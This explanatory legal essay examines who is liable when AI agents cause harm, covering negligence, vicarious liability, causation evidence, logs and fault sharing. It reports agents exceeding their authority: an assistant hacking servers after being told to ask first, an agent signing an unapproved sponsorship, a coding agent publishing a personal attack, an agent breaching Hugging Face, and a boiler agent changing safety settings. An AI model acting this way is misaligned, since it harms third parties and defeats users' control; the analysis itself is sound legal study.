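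A court judges each of these choices by what that party knew or should have known, and the risk rule limits liability to the dangers that made the choice careless. If Alice had put no spending limit on her card, she would have been careless because the agent might overspend. A break-in at the hosting company is not part of that risk, so the missing limit would not make her liable for it. She would be much more exposed to liability if she had turned off every approval and told the agent to get her a place whatever it took, because the danger of that instruction is that the agent will break somebody's rules.

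IMDA's working group of Singapore lawyers disagreed about whether anyone could have foreseen the hack. One argument was that hacking is an abnormal escalation for an assistant that runs daily errands. Another was that everybody knows agents behave unexpectedly, so even unexpected behavior is foreseeable. The second argument relies on a description of the risk so broad that any harm would count as foreseeable, and the paper accepts that foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone defined a type of harm.

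Alice could also dispute factual cause. If she had forgotten to tell the agent to ask permission, the omission probably would have made no difference, because the agent went ahead even when told to ask. IMDA makes a similar point but warns that an agent's written reasoning may not accurately explain its behavior.

### Steps that the user cannot inspect

Reading 900 actions at 30 seconds each takes seven and a half hours. Few people would use an agent that needed so much attention, and many could not tell a dangerous command from a harmless one anyway. IMDA recognizes that constant monitoring would be a heavy burden, and reports a proposal to judge people like Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". Gabison and Xian add that users may have difficulty finding a defect in an agent and may be unable to fix one they find.

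It would be unfair to call a consumer careless merely for missing an agent's bad step. Someone who rents a car with a hidden brake fault is not careless when the brakes fail, unless he drove on after the warning light came on. A consumer likewise remains responsible for decisions that require no technical knowledge, such as whether to hand over a bank password, set a spending limit, or keep using an agent that has already ignored instructions once.

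Courts can expect more of professional users. A property company can test an agent on one building first, pay someone to review changes to safety settings, or buy a different system. If nobody can inspect what an agent does, using it for dangerous work may itself be careless. Abungu similarly argues that developers chose the unpredictability of their systems. The argument is stronger against a landlord, who can go back to having a person set the boiler.

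Regulators may influence what courts expect. An overview in Solicitors Journal quotes the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's warning that bank boards "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". The overview notes that accountability to a regulator does not necessarily settle who is liable in a private lawsuit, but a bank that ignored such guidance would struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

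### Employers, employees and contractors

Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), an employer is liable for torts that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Under § 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, employees act within that scope when they do assigned work or something else subject to the employer's control, and outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct without intending to serve any purpose of the employer. Lawyers call a small departure from the job a detour and a large one a frolic. A delivery driver who stops for coffee is on a detour, and one who takes the van to the beach for the weekend is on a frolic.

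Disobedience alone does not take an employee outside the scope of employment. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival bus, which his employer had forbidden. The company was still liable because he was doing its business, even though he did it improperly. If Alice's assistant had been a human employee who broke into the servers to book her class, her instruction to ask first would not by itself have protected her from liability.

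Vicarious liability also changes whose foresight matters. The employer need not have foreseen anything, but the employee must have committed a tort. If the tort is negligence, the danger must be one that a reasonable person doing the employee's job would have foreseen. A landlord who employs a heating engineer is therefore liable if the engineer carelessly lets Legionella grow in the tank, even if the landlord has never heard of the bacteria. If courts treated the boiler agent as an employee and held it to the standard of a competent engineer, the tenant would have a very strong case.

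A client is generally not vicariously liable for harm caused by an independent contractor. Courts distinguish employees from contractors mainly by whether the hiring party can direct how the work is done or only specify the result. Section 220 of the older Restatement (Second) of Agency adds other factors, including the skill required, the length of the relationship and whether the parties believed they were creating an employment relationship. A client can still be liable for choosing a contractor carelessly, or for breach of a duty that the law does not let it delegate.

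### Why software is not a legal agent

The word "agent" is misleading here. Section 1.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which both agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Software is not a person and cannot agree to anything. An official comment to § 1.04 treats computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in unexpected ways.

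English law leads to the same result. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement concludes that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. The final statement also discusses duties that a party cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. If an AI system causes the harm that the hospital had to prevent, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it was reasonable to use the system. Some American states put landlords under a similar duty to keep their buildings safe, which might help the tenant even if the boiler agent is not treated as an employee.

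Ordinary employment rules may also matter when an agent hires a human. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents pay people to run errands. If one of them knocks down a cyclist on an errand, a court can apply the control test to a real person, but it would have to decide whether the agent's instructions count as control by the user.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case about a chatbot's advice on bereavement fares, the deployer, Air Canada, tried to argue roughly that nobody was responsible for what its software did because the software was not an employee. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling, but it also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

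Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it was liable for negligent misrepresentation.

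The tribunal therefore never used vicarious liability. It treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own and asked whether the airline had been careful. That approach extends fairly easily to an agent that sends a customer a false price, but less well to one that hacks a stranger, since nobody relies on a statement by the company.

*Moffatt* also has little authority. It came from a British Columbia tribunal that handles small claims, and Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. In an email discussion, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024), the law academic Steve Hedley called the ruling low-level and only superficially analyzed. The airline supplied no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to consider a system that had truly behaved unpredictably. Still, a higher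 court would probably reject the separate-entity argument too, and California has since barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

### Lior's case for treating an agent like an employee

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that courts should apply *respondeat superior* to AI systems. Lior accepts that a machine is not really a servant, but justifies the comparison by its results. An AI system has no money, so its victims are in the same position as people injured by a penniless employee. The person in control, whom Lior calls the principal, can train and monitor the system, buy insurance, and decide how much to use it.

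Lior would identify the principal case by case, according to who was best able to monitor and guide the system. If a security robot ran over an infant in a shopping mall's parking lot, the mall would usually be the principal because it chose the robot's route and could watch it remotely. If the designer knew about the malfunction and had not updated the software, the mall and the designer would both be liable. When an unidentified hacker takes over a system, Lior would generally hold the system's maker liable, since an owner can do little to prevent hacking.

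The machine never agreed to work for anyone, but that is probably not a serious objection to vicarious liability, because courts could decide that the reasons for it still apply. Uncertainty about who the principal is poses a greater practical problem. A landlord cannot easily buy the right insurance without knowing whether a court will treat him, the deployer or the developer as the principal.

The most serious difficulty is that vicarious liability normally depends on a tort by the employee, and software owes no legal duties that it could breach. Lior holds that the human principal is primarily liable, but this doesn't settle which harms the principal must pay for. If the principal must pay for all of them, Lior is proposing strict liability for using AI, which needs its own justification. Otherwise, courts need a standard for judging what the machine did. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory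 of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, would hold deployers liable for "tortious harm" that machines cause in the course of deployment, and would treat the machines as legal agents but not legal persons. O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, which they acknowledge would be a significant change. A court could then at least ask whether an agent had breached a duty.

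Torts that require intent are harder still to apply. Ayres and Balkin point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so rules that depend on intention could leave harm from AI without a remedy. Gervais and Nay propose inferring intent from an agent's behavior, which is one way to avoid this problem.

Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly. These doubts weaken Lior's argument that principals can supervise their agents, though a deployer can still restrict an agent's access or switch it off. They do not affect the argument that victims need someone who can pay.

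### Yao's three interaction types

Yao would make liability depend on how the person and the agent were working together when the harmful step occurred. Yao distinguishes three types of interaction, one of which has two forms.

| Interaction | What places a step there | Who answers, according to Yao |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The person controls the work step by step and decides what to do with each output. | The maker, if the tool was defective or lacked a proper warning. |
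| Collaborative planning: the agent acts | The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. | Mainly the developer or deployer, if it failed to limit risky actions. The user may share liability if he controlled or knowingly approved the means. |
| Collaborative planning: the person acts | The agent gives advice and the person carries it out. | The person, if he ignored clear warnings to check. The developer, if the system presented guesses as facts. |
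| Autonomous drift | The agent replaces the person's goal with one that nobody gave it. | The developer, under strict product liability. The user is not liable. |

To classify a step, a court would look in the agent's log for four things:

1. whether a human set an overall goal
2. whether a chain of subgoals or actions connects that goal to the harmful step
3. whether the step was within the agent's permissions
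4. whether the agent took a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, without asking for confirmation

The second question separates collaborative planning from drift. An unauthorized step toward the user's goal is still collaborative planning. If the step crosses a high-risk line, the agent should have asked first, but that alone does not make the step count as drift.

Yao's example of collaborative planning is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The sponsorship was a means to the goal he had set, but he had not chosen or approved it. Yao compares him to the client of an independent contractor and would look first at whoever let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or an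 approval step. Heyneman might bear a share of the loss if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts. Alice's case would be treated in much the same way, since the hack was a means of booking her class.

Lior and Yao use the same control test, but Lior concludes that an AI system resembles an employee and Yao that it often resembles a contractor. Lior emphasizes the principal's control over what the system is asked to do. The legal test is more concerned with control over how the system does it, so Yao has the better argument for a user who types one sentence and leaves the agent unsupervised. A deployer can have more control over how the agent works. The property-software company picks the boiler agent's tools, writes its standing instructions and can stop it mid-task, so the company looks more like an employer than the landlord does.

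The contractor comparison also leaves a gap in the victim's protection. A client can usually escape liability for a human contractor because the victim can sue the contractor, who often has insurance. An AI agent can't be sued, so Yao puts the developer or deployer in its place. The victim must then prove that the company was careless or its product defective, whereas with a human contractor it would be enough to prove that the contractor was careless.

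Yao treats autonomous drift as a frolic, which ends the user's vicarious liability. Lior thinks that an AI system can never go on a frolic because it has no private life, and that its typical fault is "excessive loyalty", or taking extreme measures to finish its task. That describes Alice's agent well. But loyalty explains very little when the log shows no connection to the user's goal, as in Yao's example of a companion chatbot that starts encouraging self-harm. The frolic comparison is still awkward, because a human employee on a frolic remains liable for his own acts. The claim against the developer must rest on product law, which often requires proof of a safer design. A user who ignored repeated signs of drift should also remain liable for that carelessness, whether or not they are vicariously liable.

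### When the type changes during a task

Yao recognizes that one task can include several types of interaction, and tests this on an incident from February 2026. An operator set up a coding agent to find bugs, submit fixes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and blog about its work. After a software maintainer rejected one of its contributions, the agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The operator had not read the article before it was published.

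In Yao's analysis, the task began as collaborative planning because the operator set a lawful goal and left the methods to the agent. It moved toward autonomous drift when the agent responded to the rejection with a personal attack. It returned to collaborative planning when the agent published the attack, because the operator had authorized blogging and the system required no approval. The operator's liability depends on how much autonomy he knowingly allowed and whether he ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer may be primarily liable if the system let the agent publish damaging claims without review.

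Dividing the task into stages helps a court see where someone could have stopped it, but is less useful for deciding who pays. An unpublished draft harmed nobody, so the court should classify the act of publication, and the drift before it may not matter. The test for drift could also give either answer. If the agent wrote in its log that the article was a way to pressure the maintainer into accepting the fix, the article served the operator's goal. If the agent wrote that it was responding to unfair treatment, it had adopted a new goal, and the operator could escape liability. His liability would then depend on a sentence of machine-written reasoning that may not explain what happened.

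Under ordinary negligence, the answer is the same under either description of the agent's goal. The operator let an agent publish statements about real people without anyone reading them first. If that was careless, it was largely because the agent might publish something false and damaging, so the harm falls within the risk that made the conduct careless.

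## How can a court find out what caused the harm?

Proximate cause matters only after the claimant has proved factual cause, so a careless defendant wins if the harm would have happened anyway. In *New York Central v. Grimstad* (1920), a barge captain who could not swim fell overboard. His wife ran for a rope, but he had disappeared by the time she came back. A jury blamed the barge's owner for not carrying life preservers, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict because nothing showed that a life preserver would have saved him.

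The tenant with Legionnaires' disease has a similar problem. A laboratory may match her bacteria to those in the tank, and the log shows that the agent lowered the temperature to 42°C. But to win against the developer, she must also prove that a precaution the developer carelessly left out would probably have prevented the change. That is easy if the precaution is a hard limit that rejects any setting below 60°C, but much harder if it is extra safety training, which makes a bad action less likely without ruling it out. The same agent may also act differently on a second run, so nobody can settle the question simply by running the job again.

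### How much difference would the safeguard have made?

Suppose tests show that the agent causes harm in 8 of every 1,000 jobs without the extra training and in 2 of every 1,000 with it. The training would have prevented six of the eight harms, so the chance that its absence caused a given harm is 75%, and the tenant meets the more-likely-than-not standard. If the training would have cut the rate only to 5 in 1,000, it would have prevented three of the eight harms. The chance would then be 37.5%, and she would lose.

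If *p*₀ is the rate of harm without the safeguard and *p*₁ is the rate with it, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented a particular harm is (*p*₀ − *p*₁)/*p*₀. This exceeds 50% only if the safeguard would have cut the rate by more than half. Some American courts use an equivalent threshold in drug and toxic chemical cases, asking whether exposure more than doubled the risk of the disease.

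The formula assumes that the test jobs resemble the landlord's job and that the safeguard never causes a harm that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose the training prevented seven of the eight harms but caused one new harm. The rate would still fall to 2 in 1,000, but the chance that training would have saved this tenant would be 7/8, or 87.5%. If the first assumption holds and the second fails, the formula gives a minimum for that chance.

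Rates this low are hard to measure. If a tester ran 1,000 jobs without the training and 1,000 with it, and saw eight harms and two harms respectively, a gap at least that large would appear by luck about 11% of the time even if the training did nothing. With 10,000 jobs in each group and the same rates, an expert could say with 95% confidence that the training cut the rate by more than half. For a six-week boiler job, every run would have to be simulated.

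The figure is also an average over all harmful jobs, and evidence about the particular job should change it. If the training mainly teaches agents to ask before changing safety settings, and the log shows that this agent changed one without asking, the chance that training would have helped is probably above average. Judges are often wary of verdicts based on statistics alone, so the tenant should look for such evidence even if her figure is 75%.

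Random behavior also complicates the but-for test. Even without the safeguard, the agent does harm in only 8 jobs out of 1,000, so if a court imagined rerunning the job, the harm would almost certainly not happen again. By that reasoning, an extra space in the landlord's instruction might count as a but-for cause, because changing it would also have produced a new random outcome. The calculation above avoids this problem by taking the eight harmful jobs as given and counting how many the safeguard would have prevented. This approach is more sensible because a developer should be liable for leaving out a useful precaution, not for bad luck.

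### Claimants who fall below 50%

A claimant may be able to combine several omissions by the same defendant. If the developer carelessly left out two independent safeguards, each of which would have cut the rate from 8 to 5 in 1,000 on its own, both together would have cut it to about 3. The chance that the two omissions caused the harm is then about 61%, although neither would be enough alone.

Some courts let a jury infer causation from the nature of the carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. The appeals court reasoned that when an act is wrongful because it increases the chance of a certain kind of injury, and that injury follows, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. The defendant must then produce evidence against that inference. The inference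 would help the tenant if nobody had measured the training's effect, but a developer with reliable tests showing only a fall from 8 to 5 could probably rebut it.

In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in place of one. California's highest court shifted the burden of proof to the motel, partly because a lifeguard would have seen what happened. The motel then had to show that its failure had not caused the deaths. Much the same reasoning applies to a deployer that carelessly kept no log, but not to a developer that kept a full log and did too little training, because in that case the claimant has lost no evidence.

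The loss-of-chance doctrine instead compensates a claimant for a reduced chance of a good outcome. Most American states that accept the doctrine confine it to medical malpractice, and the House of Lords refused to apply it to a late cancer diagnosis in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). Courts would also need to adjust the usual formula for agents. They commonly subtract the patient's chance after the mistake from the chance before it, then multiply the loss by the difference. If the safeguard cuts harmful jobs from 8 to 5 in 1,000, it would have raised the tenant's chance of escaping harm from 99.2% to 99.5%, so she would get 0.3% of her $400,000 loss, or $1,200. Multiplying the loss by the 37.5% chance that the omission caused her harm would give her $150,000, which better reflects the harm that the omission does across all victims.

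An all-or-nothing rule gives developers less reason to install moderately useful safeguards. EU law now lets courts presume a defect or causation in some difficult cases, but American law has no such general rule.

### Logs, saved models and replays

The most useful record is a complete log of the agent's actions, with the time and result of each, the agent's permissions at that moment, and any request for approval. It can settle some disputes without statistics. For example, if the developer blames the deployer for approving the change to the tank, the log should show whether the agent requested approval.

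A log alone cannot show what the agent would have done with a safeguard in place. To test that, an expert needs the same version of the model, the scaffold, the deployer's standing instructions, and the agent's saved notes. A developer may have replaced the model several times before the case reaches court. Even if the expert restores everything, one replay proves very little, because an agent usually chooses its words partly at random.

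Repeated replays can still help experts estimate whether a missing safeguard caused the harm. Suppose the boiler agent lowered the temperature at action 611. An expert could restore everything up to action 610 and run the next part of the job 100 times with the safeguard and 100 times without it. If the agent lowers the tank to a dangerous temperature in 70 runs without the safeguard and 10 with it, the chance that the missing safeguard caused the harm is (70 − 10)/70, or about 86%. These rates are far higher than 8 in 1,000 because every replay starts where the job was already about to go wrong.

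The result can depend on where the replays start. Replays from action 610 would miss the benefit of a safeguard that might have stopped the agent from considering the tank at all, so both sides' experts will argue about the starting point. Whoever runs the replays also has to simulate the outside world. If the contractor answered an email at action 630, someone has to invent his answers to emails that the agent sends only in the replays.

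An agent's written reasoning, such as what Alice's assistant wrote before its hack, can also be valuable evidence. But a model can leave out what influenced it or give a plausible reason that had no effect. An expert can test a stated reason by removing what it refers to from the record and replaying the step. If the agent wrote that it was "responding to a complaint about high bills" but does the same thing when the complaint is gone, the complaint probably wasn't the cause.

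Mukherjee and Chang propose combining this evidence in an Operational Agency Graph, which maps how people, companies and AI systems affected one another. They would also record how the system pursued goals, what it could predict, and what safety features it had, as proxies for intent, foresight and care. The graph could help a jury follow a case with several agents and companies. But it doesn't supply the missing probabilities, and an arrow from the developer to the tank would still need supporting evidence.

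### Finding the decisive error

Before replaying anything, an expert has to find the action that caused the harm among hundreds. Computer scientists call this failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. In the benchmark, an error is decisive if correcting it, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would have turned failure into success. If a log contains several decisive errors, the benchmark counts the earliest.

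Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the logs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then asked language models to find the errors by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly splitting it and choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in only 14.2%.

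Three papers from October 2026 report much better results. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had a model trace how errors spread from step to step or persisted in loops. The model then shortlisted up to four steps and judged whether correcting each would have made the task succeed. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, fed the logs to a language model and trained a smaller network to rank the steps using the model's internal activity. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, checked how agents used the information they received, for example whether one agent had misread a correct result from another.

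The table gives the share of logs in which each method found the exact step. The logs come from the two parts of Who&When, one with automatically generated systems and one with a hand-designed system.

| Method | Generated systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, as reported by Liao and colleagues | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% |
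| Guo and colleagues | 54.0% | 31.0% |

The hand-built part has only 58 logs, so the three methods are effectively tied on it. Naming the right agent is easier, and Liao and colleagues did so in 74.1% of the hand-built logs. Identifying the agent could help a court when different companies supplied the agents.

Scores are higher when researchers plant the errors. Jin and colleagues found the exact step in 91.4% of test runs on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark of planted errors, after training on other runs from it. Investigators of a real accident seldom have thousands of labeled examples of similar accidents. Planted errors can also leave clues that real ones don't. Guo and colleagues found that a bookkeeping record revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs from one part of Who&When Pro, and they deleted the record before testing. Across 1,228 runs with both natural and planted errors,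 their method averaged 57.6% accuracy in finding the exact step, the highest of the eight methods they compared.

The step that caused a failure is harder to find in a long record, for both machines and people. On one set of planted errors, Guo and colleagues found the right step in 78.8% of runs with four to seven agent steps, but in 56.1% of longer ones. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measured agreement among human labelers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.91 on customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on programming tasks averaging 120. The type of task may explain some of that drop. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that Who&When covers a limited variety of agents and tasks, and that its decisive errors tend to come early. By contrast, the boiler agent took 900 actions, and its worst one might have come in week five.

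Much of the difficulty may come from looking for a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by assuming that each failure has only one. Tort law allows a harm to have several causes. If the agent misread a tariff at action 40 and ignored a safety notice at action 611, and correcting either error would have saved the tenant, both are factual causes. A court that considered only the earliest error could wrongly excuse whoever was responsible for the later one.

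None of these methods is reliable enough to decide a case. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge admits expert testimony only if the method behind it is reliable, and the method's error rate is one of the factors judges usually consider. If an expert simply repeated the answer of a tool that picks the wrong step about half the time, the judge would probably exclude the testimony. But the expert could use the tool to choose where to start replaying the run. Guo and colleagues estimate that analyzing all 1,228 runs cost only about $1.90. The expert would still have to connect the step to a precaution that a particular defendant should have taken.

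### Getting hold of the evidence

The deployer probably has the log, while the developer has the old model and the test results behind any figure like 8 in 1,000. American claimants can get this material through discovery, in which each side can demand relevant records from the other, question its employees under oath, and subpoena outside companies. Judges can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. They can also refuse demands that cost too much for the size of the case, which might well include running twenty thousand simulated boiler jobs for one tenant's claim.

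A claimant can usually get discovery only after filing a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible. The tenant may not even know that an agent controlled the boiler. English courts generally order less disclosure than American ones, but they can order some before a claim begins.

A claimant who cannot identify the careless act may rely on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. He did not have to prove how it got loose, because barrels do not ordinarily fall from a warehouse unless somebody there was careless.

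The inference is weaker for agents, because even a carefully built agent sometimes makes bad mistakes. The claimant also has to connect the carelessness to a particular defendant, but three parties had some control over the boiler agent. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), California's highest court let an unconscious patient use the doctrine against all the doctors and nurses who might have injured him, since only they could explain what happened. The tenant could argue that she also had no way to know what the companies did, but courts have seldom extended *Ybarra* far beyond hospitals.

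Product liability has a similar inference, which may suit agents better. A jury can infer that a product was defective if it failed in a way that ordinarily indicates a defect and other causes do not fully explain the failure. In 2013 a federal judge in California let a driver's case against Toyota proceed even though her experts could not identify the exact software fault that allegedly made her car accelerate. An agent that lets bacteria grow in a hot-water tank while trying to save energy also looks defective, unless the landlord had told it to ignore safety limits.

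### Lost records

Companies routinely delete logs, usually for ordinary reasons such as cost and privacy. In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure penalizes a party for losing electronic records it should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit. The rule applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records and nobody can replace them. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavorable to the party that lost them, or decide the case against that party, only if it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

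Suppose the deployer deletes logs after 30 days and the tenant's lawyer first writes four months after she falls ill. The deployer probably hasn't broken the rule, unless it had an earlier reason to expect a claim, such as health inspectors coming to test the tank. The rule doesn't penalize a company for never creating a log, though not creating one might itself be careless. The tenant's lawyer should therefore write early and ask specifically for the model version and the agent's notes, which a company might not think of as records. Courts can order a company to keep data it would normally delete, as a federal magistrate judge did with ChatGPT logs in May 2025 during copyright litigation against OpenAI.

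### The House "kill switch" bill

H.R. 9917, a bill in Congress, would add a duty to preserve evidence after the most serious incidents. It would also require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends.

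The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to preserve a model's weights (its numerical parameters) and telemetry (operating data) only after the Homeland Security Secretary finds that a covered incident has occurred and issues an emergency order. The company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so some data could be gone before any order arrives. This preservation duty is narrow, although the sponsors' summary, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, lists preserving forensic records among the bill's main purposes.

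Few ordinary injuries would qualify. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage, interference with a shutdown, and loss of control. One tenant's illness is far below the threshold for unintended conduct. Her lawyer might argue that the agent changed a safety restriction without permission, which the bill lists as an example of loss of control. But the definition requires the system to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and the boiler agent was trying to save energy as instructed.

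The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it may not cover the event that prompted it. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that the incident was no longer part of a test once the agent reached another company's servers, but the bill does not settle that point.

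Reports to the department would be exempt from public-records laws, so an injured person could not get them by asking the government. But the exemption doesn't mention lawsuits, and the injured person could still seek the company's own records of the incident through discovery.

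## How is the loss divided when several parties are liable?

If several parties carelessly helped cause a harm, an American court can hold all of them liable and divide the loss by percentage of fault. The tenant with Legionnaires' disease might win against the developer, the deployer and the landlord in one lawsuit. The amount she receives then depends heavily on where she lives, because states have different rules for victims who were partly at fault and for defendants who cannot pay.

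### Sharing the loss instead of breaking the chain

In *Barry v. Quality Steel Products* (2003), Connecticut's highest court abolished the superseding-cause doctrine for cases where a defendant blames someone else's later carelessness, because juries can now apportion responsibility under comparative fault. Two workers had fallen when a roof bracket gave way, and the bracket's manufacturer blamed their employer. The court kept the doctrine for unforeseeable crimes, intentional wrongs and forces of nature.

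Most states have not gone that far, but, as Kowert predicted, their judges can often reach a similar result by letting a jury give a slightly careless defendant a small share of the fault.

Dividing damages by fault is a fair compromise only if a defendant with 10% of the fault pays 10% of the damages. In some states, a defendant with a small share of the fault may also have to cover a bankrupt defendant's share. A developer in those states has almost as much reason to argue superseding cause as it would have had a century ago.

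### One $100,000 loss under different rules

Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still generally follow contributory negligence, under which a victim who was even slightly at fault gets nothing. Under pure comparative fault, the court reduces the award by the victim's percentage of fault, however high it is. Most states use a modified version that also denies recovery once the victim's fault reaches a threshold. A victim who was half at fault for a $100,000 loss gets nothing under a 50% bar but $50,000 under a 51% bar, which denies recovery only if she was more at fault than everyone else combined. The difference matters because "equally to blame" is a natural finding for a jury.

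States also differ on what each defendant owes. Under several liability, a defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any liable defendant, who can then seek contribution from the others. Many states combine the two rules, for example by imposing joint and several liability only on a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

Suppose the tenant's loss is $100,000 and the jury assigns 30% of the fault to the developer, 40% to the deployer and 20% to the landlord. It assigns the other 10% to the tenant because she kept taking showers after the landlord told everyone to stop. The deployer is bankrupt and uninsured.

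| Rule | Developer pays | Landlord pays | Tenant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Comparative fault, several liability | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability at 51% fault | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Comparative fault, unpaid share divided among everyone at fault | $50,000 | $33,333 | $83,333 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability | $54,000 | $36,000 | $90,000 |

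A 50% or 51% bar on the victim's fault would not change these figures, because the tenant's share of fault is well below both. In the last row, she could collect all $90,000 from the developer. The table assumes that the developer then gets a contribution from the landlord, and the two split the deployer's unpaid $40,000 in the ratio of their shares, 30 to 20. English law would also give her 90% of her loss, since it reduces damages for the victim's fault but lets her collect the rest from any defendant liable for the same injury.

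In the fourth row, the tenant also shares the unpaid $40,000, so she loses another $6,667. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of mock jurors, finds that American law usually divides an unpaid share in proportion to fault rather than equally. In one case it cites, two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80% of the liability.

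Under a threshold rule, a single percentage point can greatly increase what a defendant owes. If the jury had assigned 50% to the developer and 20% to the deployer, the developer would owe $50,000 under the 51% rule. At 51% and 19%, the developer would owe the tenant up to $90,000, although it could recover $20,000 of that from the landlord.

Vicarious liability can also push a company over the threshold for joint and several liability. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a Pennsylvania jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The court added the shares, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold. If courts ever treated AI agents as employees, a deployer could exceed the threshold in the same way.

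### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida jury divided fault between a manufacturer and an inattentive user in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025). According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo on April 25, 2019, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered the car and limited it to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded a warning. It hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

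McGee admitted that watching the road was his job and that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet. But Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on this road even though its manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention, and he often regained access by pulling over and shifting into Park and then Drive. Tesla had records of this but did not significantly restrict his use.

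Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to reject the design claim before trial, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. She refused because an injury can have several proximate causes and there was evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. Her reasoning resembles that in *Derdiarian*, where a careless driver was the danger the contractor should have guarded against. Factual cause was harder for the plaintiffs, whose experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. Bloom held that the plaintiffs did not have to rule this out with certainty to reach a jury.

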